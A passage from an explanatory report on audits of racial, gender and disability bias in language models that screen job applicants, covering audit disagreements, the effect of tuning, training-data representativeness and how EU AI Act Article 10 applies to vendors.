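| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
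| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | None (0.14 points, within chance) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | None (0.16 points, within chance) |

The results for gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve newer models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

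A gap of two percentage points matters more when the employer is more selective. If a model passes half of the applicants with White names, a gap of 2.12 points gives an impact ratio of 0.96, but if it passes only one in twenty, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.58.

A model can also make many arbitrary decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. The published gap implies that roughly 2,180 of those decisions favoured the applicant with the Black name and 1,460 favoured the one with the White name.

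### Why the audits disagree

GPT-3.5 favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but in another experiment it was one of seven models that, taken together, favoured women for hiring. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave these older models 120 real résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to recommend hiring a woman than a man with the same résumé. But five of the seven, including GPT-3.5, recommended lower pay for women. The direction of bias an audit finds can therefore depend on whether it asks about hiring or pay.

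A larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026), also found that models estimated higher salaries for men. It turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models assessed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

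The résumés in that study signalled gender through more than names. The female version might describe Mrs Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version Mr Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers tested 300 résumés on four models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate for every model in both roles. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where their effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

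Only that part is clearly unequal treatment of similar applicants. An employer could argue that "technical lead" describes relevant experience and deserves a higher salary, although the researchers assigned the phrase by gender. If real men and women describe the same work differently, a model that rewards the men's wording will disadvantage women even if it ignores names.

In *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and then had models assess applications. Under the plan, which Elass (2024) had registered in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the models would be told that the job seeker was a woman, that he was a man, or nothing about gender. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81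 per cent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

In one study, the average gap between women's and men's screening scores was close to zero across all occupations. But the models gave lower scores to women in mostly male occupations and to men in mostly female ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who was not involved in the study, notes that women were 4.8 points less likely to pass the first screen in occupations where fewer than 10 per cent of workers are women. He calls the differences small, at about 2.7 per cent of the score in the most segregated occupations, and recommends auditing each occupation separately.

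Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found much the same in Mexico with over 14,000 invented CVs. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when the researchers changed the applicant to a man, and men's CVs for nursing or primary-school teaching jobs scored higher when they changed the applicant to a woman. Averaging across occupations would hide these biases, much as pooling positions hid disparities in the pymetrics records, so the parcel company would need to test supervisor jobs separately.

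Instructions can also change the result, though not always as intended. In the Bocconi study, asking the models to be neutral made little difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent. Keita and colleagues cite another experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer and the job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

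An audit's findings can depend on the form of answer it requests from the model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for fourteen jobs in India, using six formats that included yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and direct comparisons. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. An audit that used only yes-or-no decisions could therefore miss a bias of that size.

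Comparing candidates side by side introduces a different error. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two picked it less than half the time when it came first, so order sometimes outweighed three qualifications. An auditor who always put the woman's CV second could mistake this order effect for a preference for women. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) examines both gender and order bias in 22 models that chose between matched CVs.

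Roy and colleagues also varied surnames, comparing those from castes and tribes protected by the Indian constitution with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but individual scores still varied greatly. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between audits to studies that test a single condition and rarely confirm that their method could detect bias. That criticism applies to some of the reassuring results. A finding of no gap is more convincing if the same test also shows that the model's answers change when a qualification is removed from a résumé. The finding for GPT-5.4-mini comes from a yes-or-no question, and the job adverts in the prompt listed no requirements, only the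 company, job title, location and date.

### Whether tuning caused the reversal

GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors all learned from web text but had biases in different directions, so training on web text does not necessarily make a model favour white men. Gao and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training produces a preference for white names, that tuning after 2023 overcorrected for it, and that developers have since got better at this tuning, but they did not test this explanation.

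Between 2023 and 2026, the companies also collected new text and built models of different sizes. The audit includes only one model from 2023, so the preference for White names might have been peculiar to that model. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been tuned with human feedback, so the comparison is between different versions of tuning, not between tuned and untuned models. The newer models may also have been trained on articles about the names used in the test, which came from lists in well-known studies of discrimination.

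To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, made ten such comparisons using open models from Meta, Alibaba and the research institute AI2. They invented candidates for 177 occupations and had each model choose between two résumés 70,800 times. Every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The candidates in each pair also differed in qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much weight each model gave to education, experience and skills as well as to gender, race and disability.

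The table compares each candidate's odds of selection with those of an otherwise identical man, white candidate or non-disabled candidate. The figures are calculated from the changes the study reports for the ten pairs.

| Candidate | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | About 3% higher | About 13% higher |
| Black | About 2% higher | About 10% higher |
| Disabled | About 3% lower | About 8% lower |

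With a 13 per cent advantage, a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. In nearly every pair, both models had the same first stage of training, so tuning must have caused most of the change. This is the best available evidence on the question, and it supports part of Gao and colleagues' explanation.

The untuned models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so tuning enlarged an existing preference rather than reversing one. Web text from 2023 may have taught models something different, or models may respond differently to a stated race than to a name. Nobody has run the same comparison on the model behind GPT-3.5-turbo.

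The figures for untuned models have a further weakness, because those models were hardly doing the task. A model that has been through only the first stage of training continues text and often doesn't follow instructions. In the study, qualifications explained almost none of its choices. Tuning multiplied the weight on the various qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew only somewhat more, about fivefold. The disability penalty grew two and a half times, so it shrank relative to the weight on a year of education, even though disabled candidates lost more interviews because of it. Much of the apparent increase in bias may therefore come from models learning to respond to a résumé's contents at all.

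### What "representative" could mean for web text

Each record in a file of job applicants represents one person, so someone can count the women. But a web page may be by a woman, about a woman, or about women in general, and a collection of pages could be balanced in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a forum where men complain about female managers would add plenty of text about women in charge.

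Training text that shows men and women in each job in proportion to their actual numbers makes the problem worse. If most depot supervisors are men, such text will mostly describe them as men, and a model trained to predict it will learn that association. Carrasco Farré describes the models in the Bocconi study as a mirror of the labour market. On that account, the bias against women in male-dominated jobs arises because the text is representative.

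An employer or vendor could try to document at least four kinds of data.

| Data | Who holds it | What "representative" might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the first stage of training | The model's developer | Enough text by or about each group, in varied roles |
| Tuning examples and ratings | The model's developer | Examples that cover each group, and raters from varied backgrounds |
| Hiring records for further training, if any | The vendor or employer | People like the applicants for the job |
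| CVs for testing | The vendor or employer | CVs like those the product will receive, with enough from each group |

The ratings used to tune a language model serve as labels. If the people who rate its answers prefer those that praise a confident candidate, the model will learn to praise confidence. Hiring raters from every group might help, but only if the groups differ in such preferences. Often the ratings come from another model, so there is no pool of human raters to make representative. The ratings then depend on the instructions that model received and how its developer tuned it.

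Developers seldom publish their tuning data, but AI2 did so for Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues searched the 110,295 safety examples among its 2.15 million examples. Gender came up in 5.8 per cent of the safety examples, race in 5.1 per cent and disability in 4.6 per cent. Examples supporting a group's equal standing were 34 per cent fewer for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent fewer than for race. Disability was also the only one of the three characteristics for which tuned models penalised candidates on average.

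The researchers attribute the penalty partly to this shortage. If they are right, the case for representative data applies to tuning as well as to applicant files. But the evidence is a match between the number of examples and the effect of tuning across three groups in one family of models, and almost any explanation that singles out disability would fit it equally well. The match is also imperfect, because race had more examples about equal standing than gender did, yet across the ten pairs tuning helped women more than Black candidates. The study doesn't report adding the missing examples and tuning Olmo 3 again to see whether the penalty shrinks, but the data are public, so someone could run that test. The added examples would have to treat disabled workers fairly because, as with biased labels, adding prejudiced ones wouldn't help.

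Some bias may not come from training data about a group. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models take part in a simulated hiring exercise with invented ethnic groups. According to Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026), the models formed new stereotypes from their experience in the exercise and sorted the groups into different occupations more than people did. Because the groups were invented, the training data could not have over- or underrepresented them. A model in a screening product might also form new stereotypes if it can see the results of its earlier decisions.

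### How Article 10 might reach a general model

If a vendor trains a general model further on records of past applicants, those records are training data in the ordinary sense. Everything said about the parcel company's file then applies to them, including the doubts about labels. The vendor could document which applicants the records cover and who made the decisions.

A vendor that only writes instructions for a rented model may be responsible under paragraph 6 only for its test data. A regulator could instead treat the original training as part of the product's development, but the vendor would then be responsible for text it has never seen. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give technical information to companies that build on those models. The summary might list the types of source and the largest websites,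 but a vendor could not learn from it how those sources affect a model's treatment of women who run depots.

Documents about the first stage of training would be a poor guide to discrimination in any case. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after tuning. Both versions had generally been trained on the same original text, so a regulator who inspected only that text would have judged them the same, even though the advantage for women was about five times as large in one as in the other.

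A vendor can still control the test data, which Article 10 covers on either reading. For the parcel company's job, a vendor could take real supervisors' CVs, vary names, stated characteristics and wording separately, and check that scores fall when it removes a qualification. It could then compare selection rates among actual applicants to look for effects that paired audits miss. It would also have to repeat the work whenever it changed models, because a vendor relying on results for GPT-3.5-turbo would have been wrong about the direction of the effect in GPT-4o-mini fourteen months later.
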